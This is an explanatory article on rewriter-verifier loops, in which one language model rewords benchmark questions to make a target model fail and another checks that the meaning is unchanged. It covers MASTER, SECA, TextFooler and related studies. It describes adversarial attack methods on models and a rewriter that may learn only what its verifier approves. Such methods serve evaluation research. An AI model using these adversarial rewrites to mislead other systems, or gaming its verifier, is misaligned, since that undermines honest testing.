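# Rewriter-verifier loops: using one language model to reword test questions and another to check that the meaning is unchanged

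## Why test questions are reworded and why their meaning must not change

A rewriter-verifier loop is an automated way to test a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The loop starts with a question that the model answers correctly. Another language model rewords the question, and a verifier, usually also a language model, checks whether the meaning is unchanged. If the meaning is unchanged and the tested model answers the reworded question incorrectly, the loop records a failure. Otherwise it tries another wording, up to a fixed number of attempts.

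The loop is one form of robustness test, which rewords questions and checks whether a model still answers them correctly. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, normally presents each question in a single wording, but people who use a model ask the same question in many ways. The model may also have seen the benchmark's exact text in its training data, a problem known as data contamination, and answer correctly only when the wording is familiar. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran a large robustness test in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and gave the paraphrases to 34 models. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, but their scores fell significantly.

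### The answer has to carry over

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a loop of this kind in *SECA*. One of their examples is the question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", whose answer is 12. If the question is reworded as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", the answer is still 12, and a model that now gives another number has made a mistake. But if the rewording changes the equation to 24 = 3p, the right answer becomes 8. Because the answer key still lists 12, an automatic scorer marks a correct reply of 8 as wrong.

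The edit that produces 24 = 3p changes less text than the valid rewording, replacing one character rather than most of the sentence. This is why Liang and colleagues ask for equivalence and reject similarity as a sufficient test.

Meaning preservation is the requirement that a reworded question ask the same thing as the original. A rewording that meets this requirement usually has the same correct answer, but not always. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a task of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Nor does an unchanged answer show that the meaning is unchanged, since the equation 36 = 3p also has the answer 12 but is a different question. Test designers therefore have to state what counts as the same question.

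### Terms, and two ways to measure the checker

The target is the model under test. The rewriter is the model that proposes new wordings, called rewrites, and the verifier decides whether each rewrite keeps the original meaning. Other papers use names such as proposer, attacker, judge and feasibility checker. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, use "rewriter" and "verifier" for the parts of their loop, MASTER, and call its main result the test failure rate. Among questions the target first answered correctly, this is the share for which the loop finds a rewrite that the verifier approves and the target gets wrong. If the target starts with 300 correct answers and the loop finds such a rewrite for 90 of them, the rate is 30%. A question counts if the target fails one approved rewrite, even if it answers others correctly.

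A verifier can approve a rewrite whose meaning has changed (a false approval) or reject one that was sound (a false rejection). False approvals add failures to the results that the target did not commit. A false rejection uses up an attempt, and if the target would have failed the rewrite, a real weakness goes uncounted. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) reports a false approval from the checking of prose passages. A DeepSeek model acting as judge rejected a change from "often mistake" to "always mistake" when it was the only edit. When the same change was part of a broader rewrite, the judge mentioned it, called it minor and approved it.

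Two figures measure how well a verifier filters out rewrites that change a question's meaning, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose a rewriter produces 1,000 rewrites, and careful human readers find that 100 of them changed the meaning.

| | Verifier passes | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meaning unchanged | 760 | 140 (false rejections) | 900 |
| Meaning changed | 40 (false approvals) | 60 | 100 |
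| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Verifier precision is the share of passed rewrites that are valid, here 760 of 800, or 95%. The false approval rate is the share of changed rewrites that the verifier passes, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Precision is high despite these misses mainly because the rewriter seldom changed the meaning. If the rewriter changed the meaning half the time, precision would drop to about 68%, even though the verifier's own error rates stayed the same.

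Precision is easier to measure because human annotators only have to read the rewrites that the verifier approved. To measure the false approval rate, they need a set of rewrites known to change the meaning, including those the verifier rejected.

### History: word substitution, 2018 to 2022

Researchers were altering text to make models fail well before language models could reword it. They called the results adversarial examples, a term from image recognition, where a change too slight for a person to see can alter a model's answer. Readers can see any change to a text, so researchers usually swapped a few words for near-synonyms instead. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes one such attack, which used a genetic algorithm to search for swaps that changed a model's classification of film reviews and of sentence pairs. In a human study, readers found the altered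 texts similar to the originals and still classified them correctly.

TextFooler, introduced by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, became a standard attack of this type. It deletes each word of a text in turn to find which ones most affect the target model's prediction. Starting with the most important word, it looks up the nearest synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and tries them one by one until the prediction changes. To limit changes in meaning, it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences and lie close together for related texts. Cosine similarity measures this closeness, with a maximum of 1. TextFooler discards a swap if the similarity of the two words, or of the whole text before and after, falls below a threshold. It cut the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model of the time, on short film reviews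 from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six.

Morris and colleagues tested whether these altered texts kept their original meaning. They drew 100 successful examples from TextFooler and 100 from the 2018 genetic attack on each dataset, and collected ten ratings of each example from paid online workers. The workers saw both versions side by side and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers set the threshold at an average of 4, but TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

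The wording of the question put to human raters matters because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" two texts were. In one example, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike" in a favourable film review. BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, even though "baffling" and "sappy" are fair reasons to call a review negative.

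The team then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its checks. They used further ratings to set the similarity threshold at 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole texts, and they added a grammar checker. Jin and colleagues report that the old threshold for words was 0.7, while Morris and colleagues report 0.5. Average ratings rose to around 4. The attack's success rate fell sharply on all five datasets, for example from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. The grammar checker contributed little to this drop. On the long film reviews, removing it raised the success rate only to 15.0%, while removing the word threshold raised it to 87.1%.

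These low figures are probably not the true failure rates either. A threshold of 0.98 must also block some sound rewordings, so part of the fall may come from false rejections. The ratings were also noisy. On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the same point on the scale for the original attacks' examples. The comparison between the two attacks is more reliable. TextFooler had appeared stronger than the genetic attack because it used a laxer check. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same checks, the genetic search found slightly more failures (12.0% against 10.6% on short film reviews, under the strict thresholds).

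*Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that most attack methods fooled the classifier but often failed to preserve the original label. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to standard language tasks and had five people label the output. At least four of the five agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. Some of the remaining 90% were merely ambiguous rather than changed in meaning, but none could serve as a fair test question.

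One response was to replace the similarity threshold with a trained checker. Le, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models*, trained a paraphrase detector for requests to a voice assistant and counted an attack as successful only if the detector accepted the new wording. On German data, this lowered the success rate of one letter-scrambling attack from 92.38% to 27.59%. They treated two requests as equivalent if the user's intent was the same, so they accepted "give this textbook a three" as a rewrite of "rate this textbook a zero" because both are requests to rate a book. This standard is suitable for testing intent recognition, but it would invalidate a test in which the number is the answer.

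### Language models take over the rewording and the checking

Large language models could reword whole questions fluently and could also compare two questions on request. Meta Probing Agents, from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, was an early system that gave them both jobs. It applied five fixed principles to existing benchmark questions:

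- paraphrase the question
- paraphrase the answer choices
- shuffle the choices
- add context that does not help with the answer
- add a further wrong choice

Shuffling needs only ordinary code. For each of the other changes, a rewriter model produced the new version and a judge model answered "yes" or "no" to whether it was acceptable. After a "no", the rewriter tried again. GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, was both the rewriter and the judge.

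When all five principles were applied, GPT-4-Turbo's own score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 84.40% to 68.86%. Paraphrasing the questions alone lowered it to 78.43%, so more than half of the drop appeared only with the other changes. Some of those changes, such as adding a plausible wrong answer, go beyond rewording and make a question harder.

Thirty people with university degrees checked 1,800 of the new questions. They judged 94% equivalent to the originals and found that the recorded answer was still correct for 97%. The 3% of wrong answers is small compared with the fall of more than 15 points, which suggests that most of the fall was real. Still, when Zhu and colleagues looked through 50 grade-school mathematics problems that GPT-4-Turbo had solved in the original form but not in the new one, they found that the meaning of some had changed.

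The judge's instructions help explain how that could happen. For a paraphrased question, the judge had to decide whether both versions were "effectively assessing the same concept or knowledge area". By that standard, 24 = 3p could pass as a version of 24 = 2p, since both test whether someone can solve a simple equation. The strength of the models also mattered. Manual inspection showed that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro missed many changes in meaning when used as judges. When these weaker models did the rewriting instead, they altered questions in subtle ways that GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, did not reliably catch. Zhu and colleagues give no error rates for these trials.

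### From a fixed set to a search

Meta Probing Agents sent a rejected question back for another try, but did not take into account how any particular tested model had answered. All six models in the study answered questions made in the same way, just as all 34 models in the study by Lunardi and colleagues answered the same five paraphrases. This kind of design measures how a typical change of wording affects models' performance, and makes the models easy to compare.

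Later loops search for the failures of one target model. In MASTER, the rewriter receives the target's earlier answers and the verifier's verdicts before it writes the next version. SECA instead favours rewrites that make a chosen wrong answer more probable. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends SECA's search from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, again using language models to reword the questions and check the rewrites.

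Some evidence suggests that failures differ enough between models to be worth searching for one model at a time. Hou and colleagues took rewrites that had caused a small Llama model with one billion parameters to fail and gave them to a stronger reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1. Only 17.73% caused that model to fail too. Of the rewrites that had caused the stronger model to fail, 72.97% also caused the Llama model to fail. Testers using a fixed set built around the weak model's failures would have learned little about the strong one.

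The evidence is less clear on whether a search finds more failures than a good fixed set. MASTER at first beat GSM-Plus, a set of altered mathematics problems that people helped to construct, by 15 to 24 percentage points on three targets. In a later comparison with equal numbers of attempts, GSM-Plus produced the higher failure rate on both targets tested, with 96.70% against 94.00% on the small Llama model and 84.00% against 61.67% on the DeepSeek model. Automation and the ability to fit the test to the target are therefore stronger reasons to use the loop than the number of failures it finds.

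A search for rewrites that the target gets wrong also depends more on its verifier than a fixed set of questions does. In a fixed set, an outdated answer affects at most one question in each target's score. MASTER stops searching on a question at the first rewrite that the verifier approves and the target seems to get wrong, so a wrongly approved rewrite can end the search just as a real mistake by the target does.

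## One run of the loop from question to verdict

MASTER starts with a benchmark question, its correct answer, and a target model that has already answered the question correctly. Hou, Xiao and colleagues first described the loop as AR-Checker in *Automatic Robustness Stress Testing of LLMs as Mathematical Problem Solvers* (2025), then renamed it MASTER in a later version of the paper, published in July 2026. Most of their questions come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500, a harder set of 500 math problems. For each target, they drew 300 of the GSM8K questions it had answered correctly and used all the MATH-500 questions it had answered correctly.

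To select these questions, Hou and colleagues had a language model decide which of the targets' replies were correct. A simple rule that takes the last number in a reply sometimes picks the wrong one, because the targets do not always state their answers in the same format. When they checked the model's decisions against human judgment on 400 replies, 98.9% of the replies it had marked as correct were correct. At that rate, about three of the 300 GSM8K questions would be included by mistake, because the target had already answered them incorrectly before they were reworded.

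### What each model receives and returns

The loop runs N independent searches, or streams, on the same question. Each stream has up to K rounds, and each round produces one rewrite, so the attempt budget is M = N × K. Hou and colleagues used five streams of three rounds, which allows at most 15 rewrites per question. Each stream follows these steps:

1. The stream's history starts with the original question and its correct answer.
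2. The rewriter receives the history and returns a new wording.
3. The target receives only the new wording and returns an answer.
4. The verifier receives the original question, the correct answer, the rewrite and the target's answer. It returns one of four verdicts, labelled A to D.
5. The loop adds the rewrite, the target's answer and the verdict to the history.
6. If the verdict is D, the loop saves the rewrite and stops all five streams. Otherwise the stream goes back to step 2, unless it has used up its three rounds.

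In the second round, the rewriter therefore has one earlier attempt to learn from, and in the third it has two. The streams do not share histories, so a rewriter in one stream cannot learn from a rewrite that failed in another. The target receives no history and answers each rewrite as a new question.

All five streams start with the same information, but their first rewrites differ because Hou and colleagues set the rewriter's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 1. They set the temperature to 0 for the target and the verifier so that each would always give the same output for the same input. In most experiments, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct served as both rewriter and verifier. For problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, GPT-5 took both roles.

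The rewriter's instructions describe the exchange as a chat with an evaluator. The rewriter must write a question that other language models are more likely to get wrong, while keeping the core meaning and the answer the same. The new question must stay clear and concise, and any added complication must suit the subject. The rewriter first writes a few sentences about the feedback and its plan for the next change, then the new question. Only the question goes to the target model.

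The verifier compares the two questions, then checks the target's answer against the recorded one and gives its verdict. Its instructions do not define "core meaning". They ask whether the meaning has changed "due to added distracting information", which could draw attention away from other changes, such as an altered number. They also do not tell the verifier to solve the rewritten question, and no other step works out the correct answer, so the loop relies on the verifier's judgment that the old answer still applies.

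If none of the 15 rewrites receives a D, the target passes the test on that question. The algorithm does not require the target to answer all the rewrites correctly, although Hou and colleagues describe a pass that way. If the verifier decides that all 15 rewrites changed the meaning, the target passes without answering a valid rewrite.

### Why only one verdict counts as a failure

The four verdicts cover every combination of two judgments: whether the meaning changed, and whether the target's answer matches the recorded one.

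| Verdict | Core meaning | Target's answer | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Changed | Does not match | Continues |
| B | Changed | Matches | Continues |
| C | Unchanged | Matches | Continues |
| D | Unchanged | Does not match | Records a failure and stops |

The target fails only when it gives a wrong answer to a valid rewrite, which is verdict D. A correct answer to a valid rewrite gets a C. The other two verdicts are for rewrites that change the question. If 24 = 2p becomes 24 = 3p, a reply of 8 differs from the original answer of 12 but is correct for the new equation, so it should get an A. If 24 = 2p becomes 36 = 3p instead, the correct answer is still 12, and that reply should get a B.

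A false approval by the verifier turns an A into a D, which adds a false failure to the count, or a B into a C, which adds none. The verifier can also misread the target's answer. A correct reply to a valid rewrite then counts as a D, even though the verifier judged the rewrite's meaning correctly.

### A worked example: Marie's pizza order

Hou and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about a shopping bill. Marie buys a chicken meal for $12, five packs of milk at $3 each, four apples at $1.50 each, and some boxes of pizza at $8.50 each. She pays $50 in total. The question is how many boxes of pizza she ordered. The other items cost 12 + 15 + 6 = $33, which leaves $17 for pizza, so the answer is 2.

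In the first round, the rewriter changes the order of the items and sets the scene in a grocery store. All the prices and quantities stay the same. The target again calculates that the other items cost $33 and answers correctly, so the verdict is C.

In the second round, the rewriter returns to the original order and adds two bottles of water at $0.50 each and a $2 discount. Marie still pays $50, so her bill before the discount must have been $52. The items other than pizza now cost $34, which leaves $18 for pizza. That would buy about 2.1 boxes, so the question no longer has a whole-number answer. Hou and colleagues explain that the discount was meant to offset the cost of the water, but the rewriter miscalculated it. A $1 discount would have worked.

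The target also makes a mistake in this round. It subtracts the discount from the $50, although Marie paid that amount after the discount. This leaves $14 for pizza, and the target rounds the result down to one box. The verifier gives an A because the meaning has changed. The loop has no correct answer to compare with the target's and does not count the mistake as a failure.

In the third round, the rewriter keeps the water but removes its effect on the bill. Marie picks up three bottles at $0.75 each and returns them before paying. The question also includes an instruction to ignore them. The other items again cost $33, and the correct answer is again 2. The target answers 5, so the verdict is D. The loop saves this rewrite and stops.

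Hou and colleagues attribute the error to the target including the water in the total, but this explains only part of it. If the target had added the $2.25 for water and done everything else correctly, it would have found $14.75 left, enough for one box. Instead, it subtracted only the water from the $50 and left out the other $33, then divided the remaining $47.75 by $8.50 and rounded down to 5.

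MASTER's standard of "core meaning" lets a rewrite add irrelevant information. The third version in the example includes an event that is not in the original, and the target has to recognise that it is irrelevant. A failure in MASTER can therefore come from a distraction as well as from the new wording. Liang and colleagues do not allow a rewrite to add information, so SECA's checker should reject this version.

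### What a run costs

Each attempt calls the rewriter, the target and the verifier once, so a search that uses all 15 attempts makes 45 calls. Asking the target the original question takes only one. Most searches that find a failure stop before the 15th attempt. Hou and colleagues measured the average number of queries needed to find a failure and the average time to test one question, using four Nvidia 4090 graphics cards.

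| Target | GSM8K: queries | GSM8K: seconds | MATH-500: queries | MATH-500: seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 4.4 | 31.9 | 4.0 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 7.5 | 45.7 | 5.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 12.2 | 48.8 | 5.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (8B) | 11.6 | 61.3 | 11.1 | 63.6 |

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Hou and colleagues do not define "query". All the averages are below 15, which is consistent with counting each rewrite, including the three model calls it takes, as one query.

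A full first round has five rewrites, but the smallest model, which fails on most questions, needs fewer than five queries on average. The DeepSeek model takes longer than Llama 3 on GSM8K despite using slightly fewer queries, probably because it is a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. At these speeds, testing 300 GSM8K questions one after another would take about 2.7 hours for the smallest model and 5.1 hours for the DeepSeek model.

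Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the loop needs more computation than a fixed benchmark.

### The verifier receives the target's answer

MASTER's verifier is given the target's answer when it checks whether a rewrite has kept its meaning. The answer could help it catch a changed question. If a target works through 24 = 3p and replies 8, its working repeats the altered number and gives the verifier a second chance to detect the change. But the answer could also mislead the verifier. A convincing wrong solution might make a valid rewrite look like a different question, which would hide a real failure. Or the verifier might treat any mismatch as a sign that the distraction had worked, and approve a rewrite that it would have rejected without seeing the answer. Hou and colleagues do not report a comparison with a verifier that receives only the two questions.

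Related evidence suggests that such a comparison would be worthwhile. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that when a language model grading a text can see an earlier score, that score can shift the new one. In a test on one combination of model and task, neither asking the judge to reason step by step nor warning it about the bias reduced the effect. A target's answer is not a score, so the size of the effect may not carry over to MASTER.

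In SECA, the checker sees a rewrite only if it has already made the chosen wrong answer more probable. The checker receives the original question, its correct answer and the rewrite, but not the target model's response. Liang and colleagues include the correct answer to make the comparison easier. The checker judges only whether the two questions are equivalent.

Another option is to check the rewrite before any target answers it. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) does this with programming problems. A generator model rewrites each problem until a panel of four code-writing models fails. Before a rewrite goes to the panel, a trusted program has to reproduce the stated output for every example in it, and a model outside the panel has to solve it. A separate verifier also scores how faithful the rewrite is to the original. No model may have two roles,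 whereas in MASTER the same model usually writes and checks the rewrites.

In Marie's second round, this kind of check would have removed the faulty question before it reached the target. The check is harder to set up for word problems because they don't come with a program that can solve any new version. The tester would have to write one or trust another language model to find the answer.

### One call makes both judgments

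MASTER also asks the verifier to judge the meaning and the answer in a single call. This saves a call on each attempt, but one judgment may affect the other. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests for this effect by having judges from the Qwen3 and Llama families assess the same responses against several criteria, either in separate calls or all in one. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. Random variation does not explain the mismatches, since repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time.

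The effect appeared even with two criteria, the number used in MASTER. When Qwen3-32B scored answers to research questions from 0 to 4, its scores differed by an average of 0.20 points between judging two criteria in one call and judging each in a separate call. With eight criteria, the average difference was 0.36 points.

These shifts do not show that joint judgments are worse. On the medical conversations, the researchers also compared each judge with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The smaller Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in joint calls (77.3%) than in separate ones (72.9%), while Qwen3-32B agreed slightly less often (81.5% against 83.0%). GPT-4.1 can be wrong, so these figures are only a rough guide to accuracy.

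Other studies have found mixed results from judging each criterion in a separate call. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that handle images as well as text, reports that GPT-4o did worse on every measure when it judged all the criteria in one call. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of twelve judges with human preferences between pairs of responses, using five criteria. Separate calls made little difference on average when the judges gave only verdicts, but they lowered every judge's score when the judges also had to write reasons.

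MASTER's verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so the second of these conditions matches it more closely. But Mikhailov and colleagues did not test equivalence checking between questions, which is a different task from choosing the better of two responses. Their result is a reason to try both arrangements before assuming that separate calls would make MASTER more accurate.

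Splitting verification into separate calls would not have to double the number of calls. A tester could compare the answers first and check the meaning only when they differ, because a matching answer can never lead to a D. But the rewriter would then get no feedback on whether a rewrite that the target answered correctly had kept the original meaning. In Marie's first round, for example, the feedback would show that the target had given the expected answer, but not that the new wording was valid.

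## How the rewriter proposes new versions

MASTER instructs its rewriter to use "creative methods" of its own choosing instead of giving it a list of techniques. Hou and colleagues argue that any list written by people will miss some weaknesses and go out of date as models change, whereas a stronger rewriter should encode more knowledge of where other models go wrong. Other systems give the rewriter more direction, either by varying the wording of the request or by naming the changes it should make.

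### Free invention, random wording and listed principles

Liang and colleagues vary the wording of their requests to the rewriter because a model asked for several versions of a question may return copies of the original or of each other, a problem they call semantic collapse. For each request, SECA fills a sentence template with a randomly chosen verb (one of 19, such as "recast" or "compose"), style (one of 13, such as "nuanced" or "clever") and name for the task (one of 14, such as "restatement" or "alternate phrasing"). The three lists alone allow 3,458 combinations.

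None of these instructions include making the question harder. SECA's rewriter only has to reword the question it receives, and the search then keeps the versions that make a wrong answer more likely. MASTER's rewriter has to write wording intended to cause a wrong answer.

Hou and colleagues also tried giving MASTER's rewriter a list of 14 principles they had written, including spelling errors, synonyms, a different word order and extraneous information. They compared the usual free rewriting with using all 14 principles in every stream and with using five principles drawn at random for each stream. The table gives the test failure rates on GSM8K.

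| Instructions | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No principles | 94.00% | 78.33% | 64.00% |
| All 14 principles | 94.00% | 73.67% | 56.33% |
| Five principles per stream | 91.67% | 77.00% | 60.00% |

Free rewriting never did worse than the alternatives, but the evidence that it does better is weak. The largest gap, on Llama 3, is 23 of 300 questions. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between two independent samples of that size about one time in twenty.

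Some of the principles also encourage the rewriter to change the question by adding false outside knowledge, altering causal relationships or introducing contradictory information. A rewriter that follows them will probably produce more versions that the verifier rejects. This could explain part of the lower failure rate, but Hou and colleagues do not report how often the verifier rejected rewrites under each set of instructions.

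Giving the rewriter a single well-chosen hint may work better than giving it a long list. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Ambiguity*, searched for rewrites of 128 commonsense questions that would make models give wrong answers. They had a language model describe what earlier successful rewrites had in common, such as excessive elaboration or a hidden presupposition, and turned the descriptions into hints. With no hint, the search succeeded on 28.9% of questions within 20 attempts. The success rate was 62.9% with one hint, 31.8% with five and 43.4% with ten. The researchers suggest that overlapping hints interfere with each other. The rise from five hints to ten doesn't fit that explanation well, so the choice of hints may matter as much as their number.

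Lists of paraphrase types also let a tester see which kind of change affects a model. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased BBQ, a test of social bias, in five specified ways. Relative to its original score, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by 1.92% when the text became more formal and fell by 1.6% when synonyms replaced some words. The average change across all five types was only −0.12%.

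### Rewrites that become too alike

Chataigner and colleagues also asked their rewriters for five different paraphrases without saying how they should differ. Automatic rules classified most of the results as more formal wording or synonym substitution, and very few as changes of preposition. The rules often mislabel paraphrases, so this breakdown is rough, but it suggests that rewriters mostly make a few kinds of change when the prompt doesn't specify any.

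To get more varied paraphrases, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) adds a "diversity tip" about sentence structure to the request, or asks for a particular tone. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) filters the finished paraphrases for diversity before other models check their meaning, which avoids checking near-duplicates.

The problem can grow when each rewrite starts from an earlier one. Liang and colleagues show a chain that begins with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" By the third rewrite, "wild" has become "ancient", so the question no longer specifies a wild plant. The remaining versions are close variations on which ancient plant people recognise as the ancestor of modern corn, though the last one uses the phrase "historical plant".

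Wang, Huang and colleagues measure this loss of variety with embeddings. If a round produces N rewrites, with embeddings v₁ to v_N and average v̄, their spread is the mean distance from that average:

γ = (1/N) Σ ‖vᵢ − v̄‖

They derive a limit on how the spread changes from round t to the next:

γₜ₊₁ ≤ Lγₜ + Kδ

Over many rounds, the spread of the rewrites shrinks until it is no larger than about Kδ/(1 − L), where L is a number below 1, δ is the size of the largest edit in a round, and K is the most an embedding can move per unit of edit size. The proof assumes that each round pulls the rewrites closer together by the factor L, which is most of what it is meant to show. Measurements from the searches, where the spread also fell, are better evidence.

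To counter a falling spread, the method rewrites more aggressively. At the lowest level, one model makes small edits. At the middle level, two models each write a version and a judge combines them. At the highest level, several models draw on each other's versions and then merge them into one. A schedule uses the current spread to set the probability of each level.

The schedule mainly saves computation. When the search always used the highest level, it succeeded on 41.4% of questions against GPT-4.1 within 20 attempts and needed an average of 538 model calls. A quadratic schedule reached 39.8% with 466 calls. However, the printed formula for this schedule makes cautious rewriting more likely as the spread falls, which is the opposite of what the paper describes. If the program used that formula, the experiment did not test the described remedy.

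### The choice of rewriter model

Changing the rewriter can affect the failure rate as much as changing the instructions. Hou and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, their usual rewriter, with GPT-4o-mini. The failure rate was higher with Qwen on all three target models (94.00% against 89.33% on the smallest Llama model, 78.33% against 74.33% on Gemma 2, and 64.00% against 52.67% on Llama 3). Qwen was also the default verifier, so it probably checked its own rewrites, and the results do not show whether this raised their failure rates.

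They then tried the larger GPT-4o as rewriter against stronger targets.

| Target | Qwen2.5-32B as rewriter | GPT-4o as rewriter | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 25.33% | 35.33% | +10.00 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 22.00% | 29.33% | +7.33 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 27.33% | 29.00% | +1.67 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that MASTER finds more failures as the rewriter improves. The results for the first two targets support this, but the gain on the largest target is only five questions out of 300, which could easily be chance. A rewriter does not have to be stronger than its target. Qwen2.5-32B found failures in itself on 22% of questions, and in a larger model from the same family on 27%.

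Wang, Huang and colleagues found smaller differences between rewriters. After 20 attempts, GPT-4.1 had succeeded on 32.8% of questions, GPT-3.5-turbo on 30.5% and the much weaker LLaMA2-13B on 34.4%. The gap was wider after five attempts, when GPT-4.1 had succeeded on 28.9% and LLaMA2-13B on 19.5%. Allowing many attempts can apparently make up for a weaker rewriter.

All these figures count failures rather than sound rewrites, so they may include questions whose meaning changed. In the trials of Meta Probing Agents, the judge accepted some questions of this kind from weak rewriters.

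### How often a rewrite is valid

Chataigner and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence on how often rewriters follow their instructions. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to reword short scenes from the gender identity part of BBQ, with up to five versions of each scene for each of these changes:

- replace only the prepositions
- replace adjectives and verbs with synonyms
- switch between active and passive voice
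- make the style more formal
- convert the text into African American English

The prompts included examples and limits, such as a ban on synonyms when the task was to change prepositions. Two human annotators then judged each of 4,452 paraphrases, and a third settled disagreements. A valid paraphrase had to follow the instruction, sound natural and keep the original meaning.

| Type of change | Valid paraphrases: GPT-4o | Valid paraphrases: DeepSeek | Inputs with at least one valid: GPT-4o | Inputs with at least one valid: DeepSeek |
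|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepositions | 82.2% | 65.0% | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| Synonyms | 76.7% | 62.3% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Voice | 33.4% | 38.5% | 59.6% | 75.8% |
| Formal style | 92.1% | 88.7% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| African American English | 71.9% | 75.8% | 72.2% | 95.8% |

The number of attempts explains much of the difference between the last two columns and the first two. For African American English, the models' individual paraphrases were about equally reliable, but DeepSeek wrote 4.4 versions of each scene on average and GPT-4o only 1.1. DeepSeek therefore produced a usable version of far more scenes. A loop that allows more attempts benefits in the same way, although every extra rewrite also gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake.

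Many of the invalid paraphrases kept the meaning but broke another rule. When the task was to change the voice, more than half of the errors were failures to follow the instruction, such as adding synonyms. Based on the share of errors that Chataigner and colleagues attribute to meaning, synonym paraphrases changed the meaning in an estimated 10% of cases for GPT-4o and 20% for DeepSeek. For voice, the estimates are about 21% for GPT-4o and 11% for DeepSeek. For the other types, they are all below 5%.

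Small substitutions caused some of these changes. In one scene, a candidate "for" a software company became a candidate "from" it. In another, friends who were "interested" in a room became "fascinated".

The estimates are least certain for synonyms, because the annotators often disagreed about them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two people always agree, was only 0.16 to 0.23 for synonyms, compared with at least 0.75 for formal style. Most of the disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

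Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, also found that whether a rewrite is valid depends heavily on the type of change. When they prompted Qwen2.5-Max, a large Alibaba model, to restate questions about how an everyday scene continues, 98.61% of the results passed their quality check. Only 45.56% passed when the model had to alter the scene so that a different answer became correct.

After training on examples that people had accepted, a rewriter with just 0.6 billion parameters produced output that the verifier accepted 90.53% of the time. Further training, with the verifier's approval as the reward, raised this to 91.80%. Since the same verifier supplied the reward and measured the result, the small gain may only mean that the rewriter learned what this verifier accepts.

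### What successful rewrites look like

SECA's final rewrites are generally longer than the original questions and use a more varied vocabulary. Liang and colleagues measured variety as the number of different tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by the total number. This ratio was higher for the rewrites in 15 of the 16 subjects they tested. The exception was philosophy, where the original questions already had a varied vocabulary. Liang and colleagues suggest the extra variation hides the core of the question.

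Comparing the rewrites with the originals cannot confirm this. That would take a comparison with rewrites that failed to mislead the target. SECA's prompt also calls for "expressive" and "linguistically rich" versions, so its rewrites would probably be longer and more varied whether or not they caused mistakes.

Successful rewrites in MASTER often add information that the target does not need. In one original question, a candle melts by 2 centimetres an hour, and the target must work out how much shorter it will be after four hours. The rewrite adds that the candle was 20 centimetres tall. The target correctly worked out that 8 centimetres would melt, but then subtracted this from the height and answered 12.

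The target model can make a mistake even when the rewrite adds helpful information. One programming question asks for the result of `x << 3` when x is 1. The correct answer is 8. The rewrite explains that the operation multiplies x by 2 to the power of 3, but the target answers 16.

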